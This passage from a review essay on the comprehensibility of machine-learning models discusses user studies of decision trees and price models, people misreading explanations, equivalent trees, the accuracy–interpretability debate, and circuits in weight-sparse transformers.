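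Using a computer simulation, Rawshan and colleagues estimate that people who saw trees relied on a repeated change in about 43% of trials. This strategy was the least accurate but the quickest. A score for finding changes may therefore reflect how hard people are willing to work as much as what they could find with more effort.

### Whether people know how well they understand

Lage and colleagues had participants rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5 before learning whether they had answered correctly. The ratings mostly tracked response times. New concepts and longer rules made questions feel harder, and in the experiments on length, participants rated what-if questions about one point harder than prediction questions. However, online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may have been rating how long the work took rather than how difficult it was.

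In the restaurant study, higher scores and greater confidence went with different rules. Compared with people who had the rule that counts ratings above 3, people who had the rule based on the lowest rating scored significantly higher, while people who had the rule that adds up the ratings felt significantly surer that they understood their rule. Everyone's confidence also fell after the six questions, so people had apparently thought that they understood the rule better than they did.

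Piltaver and colleagues recorded people's objective performance with decision trees, but they judged measures of comprehensibility against the respondents' opinions. A measure chosen this way might identify trees that look easy rather than trees that people use correctly. Ratings can show what people are willing to read, but they can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

### Asking for the reason itself

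Almost all these questions concern what a model does or would do. In none of the studies did people have to give a set of facts that guarantees the output and contains nothing unnecessary, which is what Marques-Silva and Ignatiev require. Whether readers can find such a set therefore remains largely untested.

Piltaver and colleagues come closest with their "explain" task, in which a respondent might see a fish and have to say what would make the tree classify it as an amphibian. The respondent marks each feature as one that must change, must stay the same or doesn't matter. The features that must change answer a why-not question. Together with those that must stay the same, they should be sufficient for the new class.

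But an answer key based on the tree's paths doesn't quite test for irreducible answers. Suppose an applicant has no income, no debt and a guarantor. To get her approved, a reader who follows the tree will say that the income must change, the lack of debt must stay and the guarantor doesn't matter. Another reader might say that the income must change, the guarantor must stay and the debt doesn't matter. Both answers are correct and irreducible, but the second would count as wrong because it doesn't match a path in the tree. On a tree with redundant paths, readers would also get credit for including features that make no difference.

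Another partial exception is a 2016 experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. According to Lage and colleagues, people in that experiment described the boundaries between classes faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. Describing a boundary is closer to giving a reason than predicting an output is, though a correct description can still contain more than it needs. Checking a general statement also comes close to giving a reason. Someone who confirms that the bank approves everyone with an income and a guarantor has checked that those two facts are sufficient, but she hasn't had to find them herself or check that neither can be dropped.

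A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could see the tic-tac-toe tree with its five squares renamed as made-up symptoms, so that nobody would recognise the game. For each of several cases, they would tick the facts that together guarantee the prediction and leave out any fact they could do without. A program would sort the answers into three groups: correct, sufficient but too long, and insufficient. It would have to count every irreducible answer as correct, since some predictions have more than one.

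Guessing would be much less of a problem than in a yes/no test. With five features there are 32 possible answers, counting the empty one. For the board on which X holds only the bottom-right and top-right squares, just one of the 32 is correct. Someone who copied out the whole path would tick all five features and be counted in the "too long" group.

With a decision list, the study could also count how many people quote only the rule that fired. If most did, the redundancy measured in the 2023 experiment would understate the problem, because real readers would often give false reasons.

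The study would need at least two groups, one given no instruction and one given ten minutes of training in comparing a case with every path to the other class. With one answer per person, about 93 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% correct to 50%. Some participants in each group could see a short rule that computes the same function as the tree. The correct answers would be the same, so any difference in scores would come from how the model is written.

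Every participant should also predict the model's outputs for the same cases. If people who predict well also explain well, researchers could keep using forward simulation as an easier substitute. If people predict nearly every output but can explain only a few, simulatability is a poor guide to comprehensibility in the sense of being able to answer questions about the model.

An answer that is too long could mean that the participant missed the redundancy or that she didn't mind it. The second is a real possibility, because Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people often preferred longer rules about mushrooms. To tell the two apart, a researcher could pick one unnecessary fact from her answer and ask whether the prediction could change without it. If she says no, she understood the model and gave a longer reason than she had to.

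The researchers should also report the scores of people who fail the practice questions. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people for failing a comprehension check, nearly as many as they kept. Such exclusions make sense for comparing two formats among people who can use them, but they hide how many people can't use either. If trained participants still ticked unnecessary facts, that would support Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's pessimism about trees and lists, which now lacks such evidence. If ten minutes of teaching removed most of the errors, they would be due more to readers' lack of training than to the models.

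## When seeing the whole model does not help people use it

In those experiments, people could work out every answer from the model. Someone who uses a model at work also has to judge whether its prediction is right, and reading the model isn't enough to settle that. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people make that judgment. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses before each one.

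### One price model, shown in four ways

The participants were online workers in the United States. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its bedrooms, bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some participants had a small model that used only two of these facts:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

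Others had a large model that used all eight. With each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and picked apartments on which the two models agreed, with one exception, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model looked rather than the quality of its advice.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. After practising on ten apartments, they priced twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, then estimated the price themselves.

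The last two apartments, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms and an invented one with three, were chosen to make the models go wrong. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so they overpriced both apartments. The small model's estimate for the real apartment was $1.19 million, $541,000 more than it sold for.

New York prices might have confused people, so 750 new participants did the same task with prices a tenth as high. The table gives the main differences between groups, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

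| Comparison | New York prices | Prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction (small visible model against the other three) | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower |
| Distance from the model's price on ordinary apartments (small visible model against large hidden model) | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Distance from the model's price on the three-bathroom apartment (visible against hidden) | 0.19 lower | 0.34 lower |

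As expected, the small visible model was by far the easiest to simulate. But people didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have helped them. With New York prices, people who had a model were about 1.1 standard deviations more accurate than people without one, but the model alone was more accurate still. Participants also reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

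On the three-bathroom apartment, a lower distance is bad because it means people stayed closer to a price that was far too high. Seeing the weights made it harder for people to catch large mistakes. On the real two-bathroom apartment, participants with no model gave better estimates than those with one, and among participants with a model, those who saw the weights did worse.

For ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights of the large model were the worst at guessing its predictions. Their own price estimates were also the furthest from those predictions and the least accurate. The researchers hadn't registered a hypothesis about this, but it happened in both experiments.

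### How far people follow a model they can see

Someone whose estimate ends up close to the model's price may have followed the model, or may have agreed with it from the start. To tell these apart, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants price all twelve apartments before hearing about the model, then revise each estimate after seeing its prediction. They measured the "weight of advice",

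$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the person's initial estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. If the model predicts $1.3 million and someone moves from $900,000 to $1 million, the weight is 0.25.

Participants gave similar weight to the predictions of the small visible model and the large hidden one (p = 0.2). Labelling the large hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

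However, a small visible model differs from a large hidden one in both visibility and number of features, and the paper's analysis tables suggest that the two effects partly cancelled. Judging by the signs of the published tests, visible weights by themselves raised the weight of advice by about 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.001), while using only two features lowered it a little. In the original New York experiment, visible weights had moved people slightly away from the model (p = 0.016). The evidence is therefore better described as showing no consistent effect of visibility on how closely people follow the model than as showing no effect.

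*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) also found that interpretability had only a modest effect on weight of advice, and the effect depended on how the researchers handled the data. Outcome feedback increased weight of advice more reliably, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments. People seem to rely more on a model's track record than on how it works, which is sensible if the record is long enough.

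### Why people missed the mistakes

When participants had priced the apartments before they saw the model, visible weights no longer made them significantly worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the earlier harm. One is information overload, in which numbers on the screen distract people from an odd apartment. Pricing the apartment first makes them look at it. The other is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen or written down. People who simulated the small model well had just written down its inflated price, so they may have anchored on it.

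In the last experiment, 800 people used the small model without having to guess its predictions, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The two unusual apartments were the three-bathroom one from before, with 726 square feet, and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to its excessive prices, by about 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations for the two apartments. With the warning, the difference was zero for the larger apartment and about 0.16 for the smaller one, and neither difference was statistically significant.

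This is good evidence that people who saw the weights had overlooked how odd the larger apartment was. The evidence is weaker for the smaller apartment, since chance could easily explain a drop from 0.35 to 0.16. It also doesn't establish that overload was the cause. The warning drew attention to the apartment without removing any numbers from the screen, and the small model has only two weights and a constant, which is not much information to take in. People might also find a price more justified when they see the calculation beside it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing people equally many irrelevant numbers.

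### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

Each participant saw four explanations of either a decision tree or a logistic regression that predicted the risk of disease:

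- The model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with its weights.
- A bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall.
- A map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary.
- A counterfactual, which names changes that would have given the patient a low-risk prediction.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart might show that glucose matters most to the model, but it doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

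| Explanation | Correct on what it shows | Recognised what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the published regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. For every explanation except the counterfactual, people scored lower than that at recognising what they could not infer from it. On average they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was correct four times.

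People's confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When it didn't give enough information, people who answered incorrectly were significantly more confident than those who answered correctly, for both the bar chart and the model itself.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that people assume an explanation shows what matters most. If a counterfactual mentions glucose and body mass index, readers take these to be the most important features, though it only shows that changing them would be enough to change the prediction. The researchers also point to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand something in more detail than they do. An explanation that is easy to read may encourage this.

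They conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that misreading is common. Only the counterfactual clearly differed from the others, and people misread the model itself about as often as the map, although they understood it far less well. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. For the model itself, "cannot infer" is a debatable answer to some questions, because a complete model determines every prediction, even if few readers could work out what follows from it.

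Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found similar misreading among 316 people, most with little technical knowledge. All three had worked on the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication. The new study used a neural network to score applications for a higher credit limit, so participants saw partial explanations rather than a readable model. One group saw how much each feature had contributed to an applicant's score. Another saw curves of how the score would change if one feature varied. With only the explanation and a short note about it, the first group recognised 29% of the questions that the explanation couldn't answer, and the second recognised 16%.

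Interviews with nine other people showed how such mistakes arise. When asked which features had mattered most to an applicant's score, all nine tried to answer from the curves, for instance by choosing the steepest. But a steep curve means that changing the feature would change the score a lot, and the feature's present value may still have contributed little.

An earlier paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), proposed pairing explanations so that each covers the other's gaps, but didn't test this on users. The interviews suggest that pairing alone won't work. Even with all three explanations side by side, people often kept their original misreading, and some thought a second explanation confirmed it.

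A chatbot that told people why an explanation couldn't answer their question, and then showed them one that could, worked much better. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised 66% and 61% of the unanswerable questions. They had spent about six minutes longer on the study, and the chatbot may have taught them to answer "cannot tell" more readily. But that habit wouldn't explain why they also did better on the answerable questions.

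### Predicting, explaining and judging

Understanding a model can mean being able to predict its output, explain it or judge it, and the apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet shows how these differ. To predict the small model's output, a person only has to do the sum:

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000.$$

She can explain the output by naming the inputs that determine it, which are the three bathrooms and the 726 square feet. Judging it requires knowing enough about apartments to decide whether anyone would pay $1.5 million for a one-bedroom because it has two spare bathrooms, and the formula doesn't contain that knowledge.

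In the price experiments, seeing the small model helped people predict its output but often made them worse at judging whether that output was right. So a high score on a simulation task, where people predict a model's output, is no evidence that they will know when to overrule it. A bank that wants its staff to catch a model's bad decisions has to test them on cases where the model is wrong.

Nobody in the price experiments had to explain a prediction, so the experiments don't show whether people who can explain predictions are better at judging them. A correct explanation might help because it wouldn't mention bedrooms, which the model wrongly ignores. But the reader would have to notice the omission, and the misreading studies suggest that people are bad at this.

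### Whether professionals would do better

The participants in the price experiments earned between $1 and $2.50, practised on at most ten apartments, and lost nothing if they were wrong. A professional may use the same model for years and learn where it fails, and also knows enough about the field to judge its predictions. An estate agent, for example, would probably not need a red warning to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

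The researchers' own work supports this objection. They designed the traps after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Yet the same weights distracted participants from the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts, other tasks and other models might give different results, and they don't recommend abandoning transparency. Officials might still need to see a model's workings to check, for example, that it doesn't use race.

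Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misreading, though. *Explanation Navigator* cites a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, and another by Collaris and colleagues, in which practitioners' expectations of feature importance didn't always match how the methods work. But these studies concerned tools for explaining models, and a data scientist may know little about the subject a model deals with, so they don't show whether a doctor or a loan officer would catch more mistakes if they could see a model's weights.

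The objection is weaker for a loan applicant, who is a layperson with a few minutes to spend on the printed model, much like the participants. For professionals, the price experiments suggest three precautions worth testing: having them make their own estimate before they see the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until they ask for them.

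## How comprehensibility differs from accuracy

Anyone who could do the arithmetic could work out the small model's price for the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and that price was still $541,000 too high. Accuracy relates a model's predictions to the world. It is the share of cases that the model gets right. Comprehensibility relates a written model to a person, who may or may not be able to answer questions about it. (When people apply a rule they have studied, their "accuracy" is agreement with the rule, so someone can score 100% with a bad one.)

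### Two trees that predict the same thing

Suppose a classifier has two yes/no features and predicts 1 exactly when $x_1$ is "yes". A short tree for it needs one test:

```
x1?
  yes -> 1
  no  -> 0
```

A longer tree tests $x_2$ first and then $x_1$ on both branches:

```
x2?
  yes -> x1?
           yes -> 1
           no  -> 0
  no  -> x1?
           yes -> 1
           no  -> 0
```

The accuracy of either tree is

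$$P\big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = y\big),$$

the probability that the prediction for a new case $\mathbf{x}$ matches its true class $y$. The formula mentions the function $\kappa$ but not how anyone has written it down. Both trees compute the same function, so they have the same accuracy on every dataset.

Yet every path in the longer tree tests $x_2$, which never affects the prediction, so an explanation that lists the path is twice as long as it should be. Few readers would be misled here, because the two branches are visibly identical. But if the tree tested eleven useless features above $x_1$, it would have 4,096 leaves, like the 160-page tree, and be exactly as accurate as the tree with one test.

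Accuracy can also change while the printed model stays the same, so neither property determines the other. The short tree is always right if the true class always equals $x_1$ and always wrong if the true class is always the opposite, but a reader can explain its predictions equally easily in both cases.

### Equally accurate trees of the same size

A learning algorithm that penalizes each leaf would choose the smaller of two trees that represent the same function, but it can't always decide between them this way because they may be the same size. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a function that predicts 1 when two features are both "yes".

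Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have an income and no debt. A decision tree for this rule can test income first or debt first, and has three leaves either way. If a clerk explains a refusal by reading out the path through the tree, an applicant with a debt and no income will hear "no income" if the tree tests income first and "debt" if it tests debt first. Both explanations are correct and neither can be shortened, but which one she hears depends on an arbitrary choice of order. If her income is missing from the records, a clerk using the income-first tree can't complete the first test, even though her debt already guarantees a refusal.

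The order in which a tree tests features also affects Gini importance, a common measure that scores a feature by how well its tests separate the classes. If all four combinations of two features are equally likely, the feature tested second gets twice the importance of the first, even though both play the same role in the function.

McTavish and colleagues measured how common such duplicates are by listing every tree up to three tests deep that was nearly as good as the best one. They scored each tree by its error on the training data plus 0.01 for each leaf, and kept those within 0.02 of the best score. The table gives averages over five splits of each dataset.

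| Dataset | Near-best trees | Without pointless final tests | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon use | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

About 80% to 92% of the near-best trees were duplicates of others. Most had a final test that gave the same class whatever its outcome, or were copies of such trees. But 40% to 61% of the trees without such a test were also duplicates.

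McTavish and colleagues propose rewriting each decision tree as a list of combinations of facts that guarantee a class. They shorten the list with the Quine–McCluskey method, a 1950s procedure for simplifying logical formulas. The shortened list makes the same predictions as the tree, and its combinations contain no redundant facts. When half of all feature values were missing, the list could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's paths.

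Notably, the paper, which Rudin co-wrote, calls decision trees potentially misleading because a tree shows a particular way of evaluating a function as well as the function itself. *No silver bullet* makes a similar complaint, although Rudin and her colleagues still regard the rewritten model as interpretable.

### What the later paper corrects

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accept that removing duplicates matters but object to using the Quine–McCluskey method, partly because it can be slow. The method starts by listing every irreducible combination that guarantees a class, and there can be a huge number of them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with $6r + 3$ nodes (tests and leaves) in which a single input has at least $2^r$ abductive explanations. The software that McTavish and colleagues had used took 46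 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped it after more than 41 hours on a tree with 45 nodes.

The method could also report that duplicate trees differ. Some functions have two equally short formulas, and the program might find one for a tree and the other for its duplicate. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by requiring the program to sort its input and always make the same choices, and their proof is correct under those conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally guaranteed that the software always makes the same choices. They present this as a possible error, which could affect the table only by making duplicates look different.

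Their own method compares the trees directly. For each path in one tree, it looks for a path in the other that the same case could follow but that ends in a different class. If no such pair of paths exists, the trees are equivalent.

For the two trees that predict $x_1$, this takes four comparisons. The short tree's path to 1 requires $x_1$ to be "yes", which contradicts both of the longer tree's paths to 0. The short tree's path to 0 likewise contradicts both of the longer tree's paths to 1. A person can do this by hand, and a computer took 3.7 seconds for two trees with 1,203 nodes each.

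Equivalent classifiers have the same abductive explanations, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that the reverse also holds. Someone who knew every abductive explanation of a classifier's predictions would therefore know what it predicts for every input, but not how often those predictions are correct.

### Whether the most accurate models are harder to understand

Accuracy and comprehensibility can't conflict for a single function, because rewriting the model may make it easier to understand without changing any prediction. In practice, they conflict if the most accurate functions have no form that a person can understand.

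Breiman thought they usually don't, writing that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He compared single CART trees with random forests on ten datasets, and the forest had the lower error on all ten. The gap ranged from small to very large:

| Dataset | Single tree, error | Forest, error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
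| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction and random forests an A+. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, whose features, such as age or the number of prior offences, already mean something to people. She argues that on such data, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the features are well prepared. Breiman's digits fall outside this claim because their features are the brightness of 256 pixels.

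Part of Rudin's argument uses an observation that Breiman himself named the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can predict about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the best. Rudin reasons that among so many comparably accurate models, at least one is likely to be simple.

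Research cited by McTavish and colleagues indicates that simple trees tend to compete well with complicated models when outcomes are noisy. For example, if some borrowers default for reasons that don't appear in the bank's records, no model can predict those defaults. A complicated model then has less to gain from its extra detail and may just learn accidents of the training data.

This makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, since thousands of near-best models could all be complicated. The counts of near-best trees are also inconclusive, because the search covered only trees up to three tests deep and so couldn't show how much accuracy a deeper tree or a forest would have gained. Breiman's results, by contrast, may overstate the gain from a forest, because CART picks one test at a time without searching for the best whole tree. McTavish and colleagues point to studies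 in which better-optimised single trees came close to the accuracy of ensembles.

Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describe a larger comparison of models on nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of the datasets, a readable "white box" model could replace a black box without losing accuracy. This fits Rudin's view that a trade-off isn't necessary, but on the other 30 or so, the readable models they tried were less accurate.

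### Classifying models instead of testing readers

These comparisons measured accuracy but not comprehension. Breiman graded trees and forests by model type, and the INSEAD researchers likewise compared white-box models with black-box models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assert a trade-off between performance and transparency, although they note that complexity is usually used as a proxy for comprehensibility.

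If every tree counts as comprehensible, a 160-page tree that matches a neural network is evidence against a trade-off, even if nobody can explain its predictions. If size is the measure, the 4,096-leaf tree for $x_1$ looks as if it needs its complexity to be accurate, when a single test would do. These studies can therefore show what it costs to restrict the type or size of a model, but not what it costs to have a model that people understand. (The same is true of Cooper and colleagues' comparison of trees with nested formulas.)

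### An experiment that measured both

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both accuracy and understanding on the same two problems. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. For the first problem, they recruited 168 people who worked in education, and for the second, 168 who worked in real estate.

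Each participant used one black box and one readable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, either alone or with a chart from SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The readable model was a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. All participants also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

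Tutoring and inspections could reach only a quarter of cases, so Bell and colleagues also measured what share of the highest-scoring quarter belonged to the target group (precision).

| Model shown | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

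Among all the models trained for the study, the best black box was only one percentage point more accurate than the best readable model on each problem. For houses, the best black box led by seven points in precision, but this model was XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, and participants never saw it. The forest they saw tied with the better of the two readable models on precision.

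In a study by Bell and colleagues, participants predicted the model's output for one case and then chose the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Black boxes and readable models didn't differ significantly on either task (p = 0.30 for predicting on both problems, and 0.09 and 0.11 for choosing the feature). But participants rated the readable models as significantly more confusing on both problems. Bell and colleagues overlook this when they say in their discussion that none of their four measures showed a difference.

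The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two groups of models were equally easy to understand. For houses, the signs of the published tests imply that people were much worse at predicting the plain forest's output than the tree's (p < 0.001). They also did worse with the linear formula than with the tree (p = 0.002). Comparing the groups therefore hid the fact that each combined a model people used fairly well with one they used badly.

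The tree did worst when people had to choose the most important feature. For houses, 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula chose the house's grade. The 76 people with the tree split mainly between living area (30), size above ground (24) and grade (20). Bell and colleagues found that many picked the feature at the root or one at the bottom, even though they had information about which features mattered. Sokol and Vogt cite this as a case of transparency misleading people. The root is a poor guide to importance because more than one feature could have gone there, as with the bank's income-first and debt-first trees.

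It is less clear how well the two tasks measure understanding. On the screens for the plain forest, at least, darker rows marked more important features, so a participant could choose the right feature by finding the darkest row. A teacher could also guess that the model would fail a student with poor first-year grades without knowing anything else about the model. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misunderstood the question about importance and answered it for the one case they saw. The researchers asked only one question of each kind per model, and none required a sufficient and irreducible reason.

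In a 2026 experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked each reader far more questions. But the trees and weights they used only approximated neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by replacing the network with the tree.

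## Neural networks whose every parameter is visible

Suppose the bank replaces its tree with a neural network and publishes every weight. A network consists of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The bank's linear model is a network with one neuron, and anyone can explain its decisions by hand. So seeing the weights can be enough to understand a network that has only a few, but language models have billions.

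### One prediction by hand

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token in its input, a typical model uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition. If a person needs ten seconds for the two, a model with a billion weights takes

$$\frac{10^9 \times 10 \text{ seconds}}{3.15 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 317 \text{ years}$$

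to process a single token, without breaks. A prompt of 50 tokens takes nearly 16,000 years, and the result is one token of the reply. For the single token, 317 sleepless clerks could share the work and finish in a year, but then nobody would have followed the whole calculation.

Even someone who lived long enough to finish the calculation would know only what the model predicted, not why. A reader of a decision tree can at least explain a prediction by listing the features on the path, which are always sufficient to determine it. In a network, nearly all the weights and every token of the prompt take part in the calculation, so the equivalent list would be the whole prompt, which doesn't explain the prediction.

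Shortening that answer requires checking other prompts. For a 20-token prompt and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, showing by trial that 18 of the tokens are sufficient would require trying every pair of values for the other two, which is 2.5 billion prompts. A proof could avoid these trials, but checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for neural networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Doran and colleagues had good reason to doubt that most users could interpret a deep network, even a fully open one.

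### Training a network to contain readable parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the calculation itself. They used Python code to train small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. This left each neuron with few enough connections that a person might be able to trace them.

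The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program deleted as much of the network as it could while keeping performance good, replacing each deleted part with its average value. The remaining network is called a "circuit". At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models.

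One circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end. The sign of that value determines the closing mark.

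A person who has read this can explain that the model predicted a double quotation mark because the text opened with one, and that it would have predicted a single mark if the text had opened with a single mark. This explanation names one token and is clearly irreducible. But it is sufficient only among prompts like those in the task. Changing the other tokens could close the quotation earlier, and the model might then predict something else.

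Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did start closing long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it use too many. The circuit diagram led the researchers to new facts about the model, which is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram alone.

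But these answers cover very little of the model. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent roughly a day interpreting the circuit for each by hand. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Six components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without first knowing which task to look at.

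In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many single weights have a short description that holds across all of a model's usual text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after words like *called* or *shouted*". To pass, the rule had to hold on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

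About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao's models passed reliably, as did about 10% from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training evidently helps, but about 85% to 90% of the sampled weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Even a full set of descriptions wouldn't explain a prediction, because each states only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

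Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At ten seconds a weight, a person would need about three years to work through ten million weights for a single token.

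### When the readable part is not what the network does

A program finds a circuit by cutting away most of the network, so the circuit may work differently from the original. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences and again got small, readable circuits. Drori then ran the program on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning therefore seems able to assemble a mechanism that the model never used.

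A further test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged…", where the next word should be "her". Drori pruned the network using only sentences whose two names differ in gender. A circuit can get all of these right by matching the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still got 81% right, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. Someone who studied one of those circuits would confidently give a false explanation of the full model's predictions.

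This doesn't refute the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted failures in the full network. Drori also set deleted parts to zero instead of to their average values, which he suspects made his circuits smaller and less faithful. He blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training works.

The bank could rewrite its tree as a decision set without this problem, because the tree and the decision set give the same result for every applicant. A circuit agrees with its network only on some inputs, so before relying on the circuit, a reader needs evidence that her input is one of them.

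### Asking the model for its reasons

Language models can also state reasons in words, which would make them opaque but comprehensible in Doran's sense. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such reasons help people predict a model's behavior. Their 28 volunteers were all students, and most used language models often. Each volunteer saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. They then predicted it again with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer also shown.

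Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy depended on how the question had changed:

| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New question from a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| Reversed premise | 36% | 40% |
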